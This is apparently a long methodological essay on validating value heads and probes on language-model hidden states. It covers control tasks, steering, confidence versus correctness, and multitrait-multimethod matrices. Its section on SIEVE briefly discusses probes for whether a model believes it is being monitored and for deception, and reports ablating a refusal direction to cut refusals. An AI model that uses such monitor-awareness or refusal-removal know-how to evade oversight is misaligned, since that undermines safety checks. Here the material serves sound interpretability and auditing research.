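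The main alternative explanation is that the value head tracks the model's confidence, meaning how likely the model is to stick with what it has written. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a score that reflects only confidence can still predict correct answers, even among attempts at the same problem.

### What control tasks rule out

A probe fitted to thousands of labelled examples may learn the task itself instead of finding information that the hidden states already make explicit. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this, using probes that label words by part of speech. The control task assigns each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so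 the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The neural network's high accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about the hidden states than the linear probe's. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

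For a value head, the greater danger is that the probe identifies the problem being attempted. A suitable control would be a second probe trained on outcomes shuffled among attempts at the same problem. In the earlier example, the model solves one problem nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Shuffling leaves those rates unchanged, so the control probe can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.90 by identifying the problem. If the real probe also reaches 0.90, its selectivity is zero.

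*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this kind of control to position. Its probes predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The real probes still beat controls whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

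The method assumes that nothing in the hidden states helps with random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. High selectivity also doesn't show which property the probe has found, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it to indicate that the hidden states encode the target property. Confidence correlates with real outcomes but not with shuffled ones, so a probe that reads only confidence would also be selective.

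### A direction built from guessing games

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its hidden states and watch what it does. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states, while ablation removes a direction or sets some entries to zero. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used steering to study whether Qwen3-8B tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed.

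They took their direction from a guessing game instead of from reasoning problems. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each try. At some point the player works out the rule, and from then on satisfies it at the first try. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations, covering 50 rules, and the team ran Qwen3-8B over the text. They computed the direction from the first paragraph after the discovery:

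1. Average the hidden states of the tokens after the one that satisfies the rule.
2. Average the hidden states of the tokens before it.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and average the differences over all conversations.

This contrasts the words after the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it" with the words before it. The score of any other text is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states and the direction, which measures how closely they point the same way.

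On 25 new rules, the direction separated "before" tokens from "after" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so the direction may partly encode position, and this test would not reveal that.

The team then had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 AIME problems and asked it each time whether it thought its answer was correct. The score was higher on the reply "yes" than on "no". This reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the direction does not simply reflect agreement. Just before the reply, the score also separated attempts that the model would usually call correct from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. The team compared the score with the model's stated belief, not with whether its answers were actually correct.

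They also sampled ten attempts per problem and counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me recheck" as backtracking. The 1,584 attempts that backtracked scored lower on average than the 2,966 that did not, at the same distance into the text. Difficulty could explain this gap, because the comparison mixes problems, and hard problems may both lower the score and cause more backtracking. The sharp drop in score just before the model backtracked is harder to explain this way.

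Steering showed that the direction affects behaviour. Steering the hidden states towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. On 225 programming problems, high-value steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while low-value steering produced longer ones with rambling explanations.

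### What raises and lowers the score

In a paired test, Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to the programming problems with four kinds of altered version. Shuffling the lines lowered the score most, with an effect size of 1.05 (the difference between the averages, in standard deviations). Replacing variable names with single letters had the next largest effect, at 0.69. Versions with logical bugs or syntax errors were harder to distinguish from the originals.

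Renaming variables consistently doesn't change what a program computes, but a logical bug can make it useless. A measure of correctness should therefore fall when a bug is added and stay the same when variables are renamed. The team counts renamed programs as corrupted code and says bugs are harder to detect because the text stays similar. That explanation fits a score that depends on how orderly or familiar the code looks. A score for expected approval could also fall after renaming, since people prefer readable names. Buggy versions scored somewhat lower on average, so the axis may contain some information about correctness.

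Preference training gave a similar result. The team trained 50 versions of the model with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely than a rejected one. Each version was trained to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest score among the options in 36.2% of tests, up from 21%. This is reasonable for an estimate of reward, because training had rewarded that choice. But the effect spread to tasks where the word was irrelevant. When the team told the models to use their preferred word in naming functions and variables, they wrote programs with fewer comments, as they had under high-value steering. Telling them to use other words had no such effect.

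Contrasting the whole paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which it happened gave a second direction from the same conversations. After preference training, this direction gave the preferred word a higher score even in the user's list of options. The value axis did so only in the model's own reply, where the share of tests in which the word ranked first rose from 24.1% to 35.9% for the ten models compared. In the user's list, that share barely changed (19.3% to 20.2%). This is evidence that the value axis tracks how the model's own attempt is going rather than how good an option is.

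This evidence fits confidence better than correctness. Lowering a correctness signal might also cause backtracking, so we can't tell from the steering results alone which of the two the signal is. But steering changed how sure the model said it was, how often it rechecked and how much it explained, and none of these measures whether its answers were right. Jiang and colleagues mostly describe the axis as tracking confidence.

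In one of their examples, high-value steering removed a sign of care from a program but did not fix its error. The task is to decide whether one string can be turned into another by sorting parts of it, as often as needed. The programs written with and without steering use the same algorithm, but the steered program leaves out the type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function handles. Both programs incorrectly output that "21" cannot become "12".

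### Confident errors and doubtful successes

Most attempts can't distinguish confidence from correctness, because the two usually agree. Suppose that 100 attempts divide as follows:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60 | 10 |
| Doubtful | 10 | 20 |

A score based only on confidence, with 1 for every confident attempt and 0 for every doubtful one, has an AUROC of 0.76. To tell correctness from confidence, the test should use only the ten confident errors and the ten doubtful successes, where the confidence score has an AUROC of 0 and a perfect score for correctness has an AUROC of 1. These errors and successes should also come from the same problems, because otherwise difficulty could explain the result. Jiang and colleagues' ten attempts at each AIME problem would suit this test if someone marked the answers.

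The test needs a measure of confidence, and the available measures disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number, as a verbal label, and as a choice to answer or decline. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of those questions when wrong answers lost points. A score that still predicts correctness after a researcher controls for one of these measures may reflect confidence that the measure missed.

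*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives the best evidence that confidence and correctness are separable. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average AUROC of 0.16. That could happen even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 0.5 and shows the rest, the rating predicts its decision perfectly, while correctness remains uncertain.

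Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probability of the chosen answer could predict. In the four models that did not reason first, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49). The case is less clear for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer is a poor summary of a long argument.

The hidden states showed a similar split. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered a factual question, and before it was told that it could withhold the answer, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would do so. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so question difficulty can't account for most of the later signal about the decision. A value head that picked up this stronger signal could easily be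 mistaken for a measure of correctness.

The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found the same for accuracy and stated confidence, with cosines below 0.04. But its accuracy probe predicted how often a model solves a question over 50 samples, which is a measure of solvability rather than of whether one attempt is correct. Perpendicular weights don't guarantee unrelated scores, either. If two entries of the hidden state always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but identical scores. Researchers should therefore compare the scores as well as the directions.

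### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict reward at every token but tested it only at the end of the question. At that point the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, so it is predicting difficulty, which the study does not control for. The probe kept its AUROC when they removed over 99% of its inputs, and they call the remaining hidden-state entries "value neurons".

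The model's accuracy depends on these neurons. Zeroing 1% of the entries in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random entries left it at 74.6%. Choosing the entries with a probe trained directly on the final reward reduced accuracy only to 66.4%. Both probes were trained to predict success, so the difference suggests that lost information about value was not the main cause of the damage. Some entries may be vital to everything the model computes, and zeroing them would ruin its answers whatever they represent. Equally large entries that the probe does not use would be a better control than random ones.

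The neurons also transferred between tasks. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the top 1% for school arithmetic and the top 1% for multiple-choice science overlapped by more than 0.6 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), so at least three quarters of each set also belonged to the other. Two models fine-tuned from the same base shared more of their top neurons than chance would predict. The probes reliably pick the same neurons, but they would also do so if those neurons simply had large activations in every context.

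Xu and colleagues compared the neurons with measures of confidence but did not control for confidence in their main experiments. The neurons' rank correlation with the model's solve rate was 0.47, against 0.08 for stated confidence and 0.09 for the probability of the first token. Neither measure can explain the neurons' accuracy, but both are weak, and the paper presents the neurons' prediction as the model's confidence.

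### Probes at intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning traces at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had another language model grade each intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict the grades. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe trained on MATH reached 0.63 on the puzzles, so it transferred only weakly.

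The team then stopped the model as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer was high enough. This used about 24% fewer tokens, with accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With the same number of tokens, it was up to five percentage points more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers. But a score that reflected only difficulty could produce much of this advantage by stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones. The study did not control for difficulty with a within-problem test or a question-only baseline, or for confidence by comparing the probe with the model's token probabilities or stated confidence.

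Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but "fail to exploit it", because the models keep writing after the probe is confident. The token saving shows that an outside system can use the probe's score, but not that the model ignores the information. The information might affect the model's later checks even if it doesn't make the model stop. Testing whether the model uses it would require intervening on the hidden states.

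### Readable heads and causal heads

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) made such interventions on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They told models to answer mathematics problems without showing working. For each head, they took the average output on problems the model got right and subtracted the average on problems it got wrong. The difference was readable in most heads, but only a few heads were useful for steering.

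The team found those few heads by scoring how far each head's direction pushed the model towards the words that typically open correct answers. Steering the eight best heads raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7%. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the same method raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and pushing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Steering the heads from which a probe could best read correctness lowered accuracy to 23.6%. In a separate test on GSM8K, reversing the direction at the selected heads lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%. The choice of heads and the direction both matter, and how well a probe can read correctness from a head is a poor guide to whether steering it will work.

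These controls don't establish that the direction represents correctness. The team measured it at the end of the question and used one attempt per problem, so they could not separate correctness from difficulty, and they did not control for confidence. The steered answers also suggest that the heads may simply promote writing out the working, which makes answers more accurate without any judgment of whether they are right. These answers typically open with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected", and continue with a short calculation. On GSM8K, Llama's answers grew from 93 to 143 tokens on average.

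### Why an effect does not name its cause

Steering shows that the internal state behind the score affects the model's behaviour, but not what that state represents. Similarly, if someone pushes the needle of a fuel gauge to "empty" and the driver stops for petrol, this shows that the driver relies on the gauge, but not that the gauge measures fuel. To learn what the state represents, researchers also have to find out what changes it when they don't set it themselves. The causal theory of validity requires correctness to affect the score. Renaming variables and inserting bugs test this, so the code comparisons are better evidence of what the value axis measures than steering is.

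A failed intervention is equally hard to interpret. The model may have another copy of the information, or the researcher may have steered at the wrong place, as the readable heads in Dutta and colleagues' experiments show. An intervention with no effect is good evidence that the model doesn't use the state only if it was well placed.

Someone who only wants to measure correctness with a separately trained critic doesn't need to show that the policy uses the critic's score while writing, because the score can be valid either way. Paired tests on edited text can show whether the score responds to errors, and interventions on the critic's own hidden states can help explain how the critic computes it.

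## How would one validate a particular value head?

To be testable, a claim about a value head must be more specific than "the score tracks correctness." For example, one could claim that when policy A attempts a new problem several times with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the head's score just before the first stated answer ranks the attempts that will succeed above those that will fail. This claim specifies the policy, the token limit, the point in the text, the kind of correctness and the comparison, and changing any of them can change the result.

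The researcher then lists other properties that could produce the same ranking, including length, stock phrasing, the model's confidence, and answers that the head memorised during training. Difficulty would belong on the list if the claim compared attempts at different problems, but here all the attempts are at one problem. For each property, the researcher writes down the result to expect if that property alone explains the ranking. For example, if the head uses only length, its ranking should disappear among attempts of equal length.

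### What each claim requires

| Claim | Minimum evidence | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The score forecasts success | On new problems, attempts that score 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time, and so on for other scores, with a smaller error than a constant forecast | Attempts that score 0.7 succeed 40% of the time |
| The score ranks attempts at a problem | Within-problem AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new problems, including among attempts of similar length | An AUROC near 0.5, or one that drops to 0.5 once lengths match |
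| The score follows the steps | Its rises and falls within an attempt match those in the success rate of Monte Carlo continuations | Agreement no better than for a score that depends only on position in the text |
| The score detects invalid steps | It falls when a changed fact makes the same step invalid but leaves the final answer right, and it barely moves after a faithful paraphrase | It falls only when the final answer changes, or falls just as much after a paraphrase |
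| The model uses the state behind the score | Removing that state and adding to it both change behaviour more than matched control directions do | A well-placed removal changes behaviour no more than the controls do |

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others unless the head is close to perfect. For example, a score equal to each problem's solve rate meets the first requirement but fails the second.

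*Privy to the Foil* (2026) offers two designs relevant to the claim about following steps. The first takes prefixes from different attempts at the same problem, at seven points in the reasoning, and checks whether the critic gives the highest score to the prefix with the highest sampled success rate. The second correlates changes in the critic's score with changes in the sampled success rate. Only the second tests whether the score follows an attempt, because a critic could score the best prefix highest even if its scores don't track when each attempt improved.

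Testing the last claim requires removing the direction as well as steering along it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that a strong push along a direction that merely correlates with the right one can carry the hidden state across a decision boundary and change the behaviour, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. The check it proposes correctly sorted 22 test cases, 17 real and five false. But its cutoff of 0.80 lies in a gap between 0.55 and 0.92 in the results for those same cases, so the check still needs to be tested on new ones.

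### Collecting and splitting the attempts

The attempts must come from the policy and token limit named in the claim, with many attempts per problem. Many problems may be useless for testing ranking. In Bulut's reanalysis, only 22 of 128 had enough right and wrong answers, and those 22 contained 94% of all the failures. It therefore helps to run a few pilot attempts, keep the problems of middling difficulty, and discard the pilot attempts, because a problem may have looked middling in four attempts only by luck. A test of forecasting needs a separate, unselected set of problems, since the selection changes how often attempts succeed.

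With 200 problems and 16 attempts at each, half of them correct, a random score would have an average within-problem AUROC of 0.50, give or take roughly 0.02. With only four attempts per problem, the margin would be about 0.045.

All attempts at a problem, and at reworded versions of it, should go on the same side of every split. Three sets are better than two, because the researcher can fit the head or probe on the first, choose the layer, token position and any threshold on the second, and test on the third only once. Bulut split 89 problems this way, into sets of 54, 18 and 17, before seeing any outcomes, but 17 problems turned out to be too few to rule much out. If the head was trained alongside a policy, the final set must also exclude every problem used in that training, or the head may simply recognise the answers.

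### Fixing the rules before the test

Small choices of method can decide a close result. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged five probes and compared them with a length-based rule, the probes led by 0.026 (0.002 to 0.050) under one weighting of the training steps and by 0.017 (−0.007 to 0.040) under another. Someone who chose the weighting after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud therefore asks researchers to register their prediction before they generate the test data. Bulut fixed every decision rule in writing beforehand and recorded three failed preliminary checks as failures instead of relaxing the rules.

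The rules should include the smallest effect that would matter. Bulut set no such margin, so failing to detect a gain from the early signals was not evidence that they were uninformative. If a researcher decides in advance that a within-problem AUROC below 0.60 would be of no use, an interval of 0.62 to 0.68 supports the claim, one of 0.49 to 0.55 refutes it, and one of 0.55 to 0.65 leaves it undecided. The right minimum depends on how the value head will be used. In the simulations with coding agents, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor reached about 0.84 or more.

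The researcher should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, and should report within-problem and between-problem results separately. In Zhou and colleagues' study of certainty, for instance, one measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but ranked attempts at the same question correctly only 58.3% of the time.

Before testing the value head, it helps to run two artificial scores through the whole procedure. The first should contain only information about task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built such a score for coding tasks, and it reached 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. If a difficulty-only score reached 0.55 within tasks, the procedure would be leaking outcomes. The second should contain a known amount of information about the attempt, such as the true outcome plus random noise. If the procedure fails to detect that information, a null result for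 the value head would not show that the head lacks it.

### A worked matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can help test whether a value head tracks correctness or solvability, the most common rival explanation. **All the figures in this example are invented.** Suppose a researcher cuts off many attempts just before their first stated answer, then measures correctness (here, eventual success) and solvability by three methods each.

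| | Hidden-state readout (H) | Sampling (M) | Text reader (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability (S) | SH: a probe at the end of the question | SM: success rate of fresh attempts at the problem | SR: another language model's estimate from the question alone |
| Correctness of this attempt (C) | CH: the value head's score at the cut | CM: success rate of continuations from the cut | CR: the other model's rating of the attempt up to the cut |

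The correlations are:

| | SH | CH | SM | CM | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 0.75 | | | | |
| SM | 0.80 | 0.66 | | | |
| CM | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | | |
| SR | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.46 | |
| CR | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The value head (CH) agrees with the continuations (CM) at 0.45 and with the text reader (CR) at 0.40. Both figures are well above zero, which is some convergent evidence, and a paper that reported only these two would look credible.

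The head fails both discriminant comparisons that can be made with two traits. Its 0.45 correlation with the continuations should be higher than the correlations between different traits across the same two methods, but the head correlates 0.66 with the success rate of fresh attempts, and the question probe correlates 0.50 with the continuations. The 0.45 should also be higher than the correlation between the two traits within each method, which is 0.75 for the hidden-state readouts and 0.55 for sampling. The head's 0.40 correlation with the text reader also fails both comparisons, against 0.52 and 0.45 across methods and 0.75 and 0.58 within them. Campbell and Fiske's remaining comparison, of the pattern of correlations among traits, requires at least three traits.

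So the head agrees better with fresh attempts, whose text it never processed, than with continuations of the text it scored. It behaves more like a measure of solvability than of correctness. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the same check in terms of prediction, where a measure of one thing should predict outcomes related to that thing better than outcomes related to its rival. It also notes that the traditional version gives no principled threshold for the size of the difference, which is another reason to set one beforehand.

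The solvability measures do much better. For every pair of methods, the two solvability measures agree with each other more than either agrees with the other method's measure of correctness. Their only failure is that the question probe and the text reader agree at 0.60, below the 0.75 between the two hidden-state readouts.

The head may not be the only problem. Agreement on correctness between the continuations and the text reader is 0.48, barely above the 0.47 and 0.46 it must exceed, so these measures hardly separate the traits either.

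How much of the head's 0.45 remains once solvability is held fixed? The partial correlation is

(0.45 − 0.66 × 0.55) / √[(1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.55²)] = 0.087/0.627 = 0.14.

Most of the agreement therefore came from differences between the problems. With 200 problems and one prefix from each, the 95% interval around 0.14 would run from about 0.00 to 0.27, so the head might still contain a modest amount of information about the attempt.

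### Correcting for unreliability

Continuations are noisy, and noise lowers the head's correlation with them. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9 for the head, 0.6 for the continuations and 0.9 for the fresh attempts. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, sampling would have about these reliabilities with three continuations per prefix and sixteen fresh attempts per problem. The standard correction then gives

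- head with continuations: 0.45/√(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.61
- head with fresh attempts: 0.66/√(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.73.

The gap shrinks from 0.21 to 0.12, but the head still agrees more with solvability, so the failure stands.

This conclusion depends on the reliability of 0.6 for the continuations. If it were really 0.42, the two corrected correlations would be equal, and if it were lower still, their order would reverse. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the usual interval for a corrected correlation is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known. Moss's formula adds their uncertainty. With 200 prefixes from different problems, three continuations each and three refitted heads, it gives an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.77 for the corrected correlation of 0.61, which includes the other one, 0.73. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed,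 and success rates from three continuations are not. To settle the order, the researcher should resample the problems and recompute both corrected correlations each time, since they share data.

Corrected correlations can be far from the true value when reliabilities are low. In a small simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Collecting better data is safer than relying on the correction. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of items, six times as many continuations would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists the rule that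 reliabilities should be the highest figures in the matrix. The continuations break this rule because their reliability of 0.6 is lower than four of the correlations, which is another reason to collect more of them.

Noise in the rival causes the opposite error, making a correlation that the rival fully explains appear to survive the control. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate summer days on which both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths rise with temperature. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the correlation (−0.02), but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat leaves 0.33, so a naive analyst would conclude that ice-cream sales are related to deaths independently of temperature. Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because the leftover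 correlation is more likely to be statistically significant.

In the worked matrix, correcting only for noise in the fresh attempts lowers the partial correlation from 0.14 to 0.08. Correcting for noise in all three measures brings it back to 0.14, because noise in the continuations had been hiding some agreement. Correcting for only one source of noise can raise or lower the partial correlation.

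### Where the matrix falls short

These methods overlap. The question probe and the value head both use hidden states, and fresh attempts and continuations use the same policy and answer-checking program. Even the text reader has probably learned from much of the same text as the policy. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* used three language models as its methods for rating 1,626 occupations on six kinds of interest. Ratings of the same interest correlated at 0.949 on average, but the study treats this as agreement between models with overlapping training data, not as accuracy. For many purposes, a human or a proof checker would be a better third method, though either would measure validity instead of eventual success.

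Sometimes each method measures only one trait. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the comparisons to 56 existing benchmarks by checking whether model rankings agree more between benchmarks of the same concept than between benchmarks of different concepts. A similar comparison works for published scores, but it can't separate traits from methods as cleanly because not every method measures every trait.

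A program can measure length exactly by counting tokens, so length needs neither several methods nor a correction for noise. The researcher can treat it as an observed covariate and hold it fixed by comparing attempts of similar length at the same problem. This can remove too much, because an attempt may be long as a result of an early error from which the policy kept trying to recover. Length is then partly a sign of the error. The report should therefore include results both with and without length held fixed. Confidence, unlike length, can't be observed directly, so it makes a good third trait.

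A researcher may want to replace the continuations with the attempt's final result (1 or 0). The head's scores can then correlate with the result only up to a limit that depends on how often attempts succeed. If the scores follow a bell curve and order the attempts perfectly, the correlation is about 0.80 when half the attempts succeed, but only 0.58 when a tenth do. Comparing such correlations with those between continuous scores would make the head look worse than it is. AUROC doesn't have this limit.

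Attempts at the same problem form a cluster whose scores rise and fall together, which inflates correlations in a matrix that mixes problems. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, removed similar shared variation by subtracting each participant's mean. The average correlation between different methods for the same symptom fell from 0.738 to 0.620, and the average between different symptoms measured by the same method fell from 0.309 to −0.069.

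The equivalent for a value head is to subtract each problem's average from every score on that problem. This removes solvability, which is the same for every attempt at a problem. The resulting within-problem matrix tests correctness against confidence or any other trait that varies between attempts. The matrix that mixes problems shows whether the head mostly reflects solvability, and the within-problem matrix shows what the rest of its score reflects.

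### SIEVE

*Probing is not enough: a validity audit for any probe*, a post on the LessWrong forum from June 2026 or earlier, introduces SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine), a checklist with accompanying software for probes on hidden states. The motivation was a probe that was meant to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it and had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt reduced the AUROC to 0.50, whereas deleting a random span of the same length reduced it only to 0.88, so the probe had been detecting the tag.

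SIEVE applies its checks in stages. A probe must beat chance by at least 0.03 and every simple text baseline by at least 0.02, on balanced held-out data with at least 50 examples per class. Steering along the probe's direction must then change behaviour more than steering along random directions, perpendicular directions, or the same direction at the wrong layer, and the effect must grow with steering strength. A separate test removes the direction. An incomplete experiment gets the verdict "insufficient protocol" rather than a failing one. The author gave this verdict to a published deception probe that beat the text baseline but had no published steering results.

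SIEVE also confirms that the steering altered the hidden states before accepting that it had no effect. When two judges rate behaviour, it reports their raw agreement beside Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the monitoring case, kappa was zero although the judges agreed about 99% of the time, because the behaviour almost never occurred. Human annotation of reasoning steps could have the same problem if nearly every step is valid.

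As a positive control, the author audited a direction known to control whether a model refuses requests. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47%. The direction still didn't receive SIEVE's strongest verdict, because subtracting it changed refusals by about as much as a control did (0.18 against 0.17). The author concedes that the standard may be too strict.

SIEVE doesn't rule out that a value head tracks only problem difficulty, because it requires neither a question-only baseline built from hidden states nor a comparison within problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues' question-only probes beat a word-based model by ten times the lead SIEVE requires, so probes like these would easily pass the first stage even though they can't contain any information about the attempt. Steering might even change how long the model reasons, and the probe could then pass as causally sufficient. The finding that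 the direction matters to the model would be correct, but the label "correctness" would still be wrong.

SIEVE also counts examples instead of problems, has no test in which a step becomes invalid, and can't detect whether someone chose the probe's layer by its score on the test data. The author acknowledges this last limit and admits choosing the refusal probe's layer that way, as the best of five. The steering stage is unnecessary for a critic that only has to score text.

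*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which covers measures of social concepts built from text embeddings, instead makes discriminant and incremental evidence the main test in its "Validity Card". The test is whether a score still has an independent signal when strong controls for nuisance features are included. With difficulty and length as the controls, this is much closer to what validating a value head requires.

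### Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity is a website that sets out a framework for claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". It has five groups of criteria:

- construct: is the thing a coherent concept?
- measurement: is the instrument trustworthy?
- internal: does the component cause the behaviour?
- external: does the result generalise?
- interpretive: does the wording fit the evidence?

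The weakest group limits the verdict, so a strong intervention result can't make up for an unreliable score. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page describes five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated", and two verdicts outside that order, "underdetermined" and "disconfirmed". "Underdetermined" would apply to a head whose results are equally consistent with tracking correctness and tracking confidence.

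Some of Mechanistic Validity's requirements apply directly to value heads. Its *Measurement Validity* page requires separate data for discovery and evaluation, either a reliability of at least 0.7 or a 95% interval no wider than 0.10, and a comparison with an untrained copy of the model. For a value head, the untrained copy would show how much of the score a readout can get from the text and its length without anything the model learned. Its *How to Audit a Claim* page also ties wording to evidence, so a score with only correlational support can be described as "predicting" an outcome but not as "implementing" anything.

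Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probes gives them the lowest tier, "proposed", unless someone adds an intervention. That rating is fair for claims that a model uses a representation, but it would be misleading for the other claims in the table above, because a critic could forecast perfectly and catch every invalid step and still be rated "proposed".

The framework covers more than SIEVE, but it doesn't mention problem difficulty either. The audit page lists five standard alternatives to rule out, such as a component that serves many tasks or a result that depends on the prompts. The case study also discusses correlated features, such as sentence length being mistaken for grammatical depth, so a careful auditor could include difficulty there, but one who only followed the list would miss it.

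The case study prints a multitrait-multimethod matrix for probes with every cell empty, to show how rarely anyone collects this evidence. It suggests checking whether a probe for one concept scores low on another, which is the wrong test for correctness and solvability because they should correlate. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* page requires correlations to be highest for the same trait measured by different methods, lower for different traits measured by the same method, and lowest for different traits measured by different methods. The invented value head fails the first comparison because its same-trait correlation is 0.45 and its same-method correlation is 0.75. But instruments free of method variance would also fail, because their correlations between different traits would be equal whether or not the method was the same, and the required order doesn't allow ties.

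The tiers are unsettled. The *Verdicts* page places "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported" and gives a small model of modular addition as an example of a validated result. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* page reverses the two tiers and states that no published work has reached the top. Until the pages agree, an auditor would do better to list the criteria a value head has met than to report its tier.
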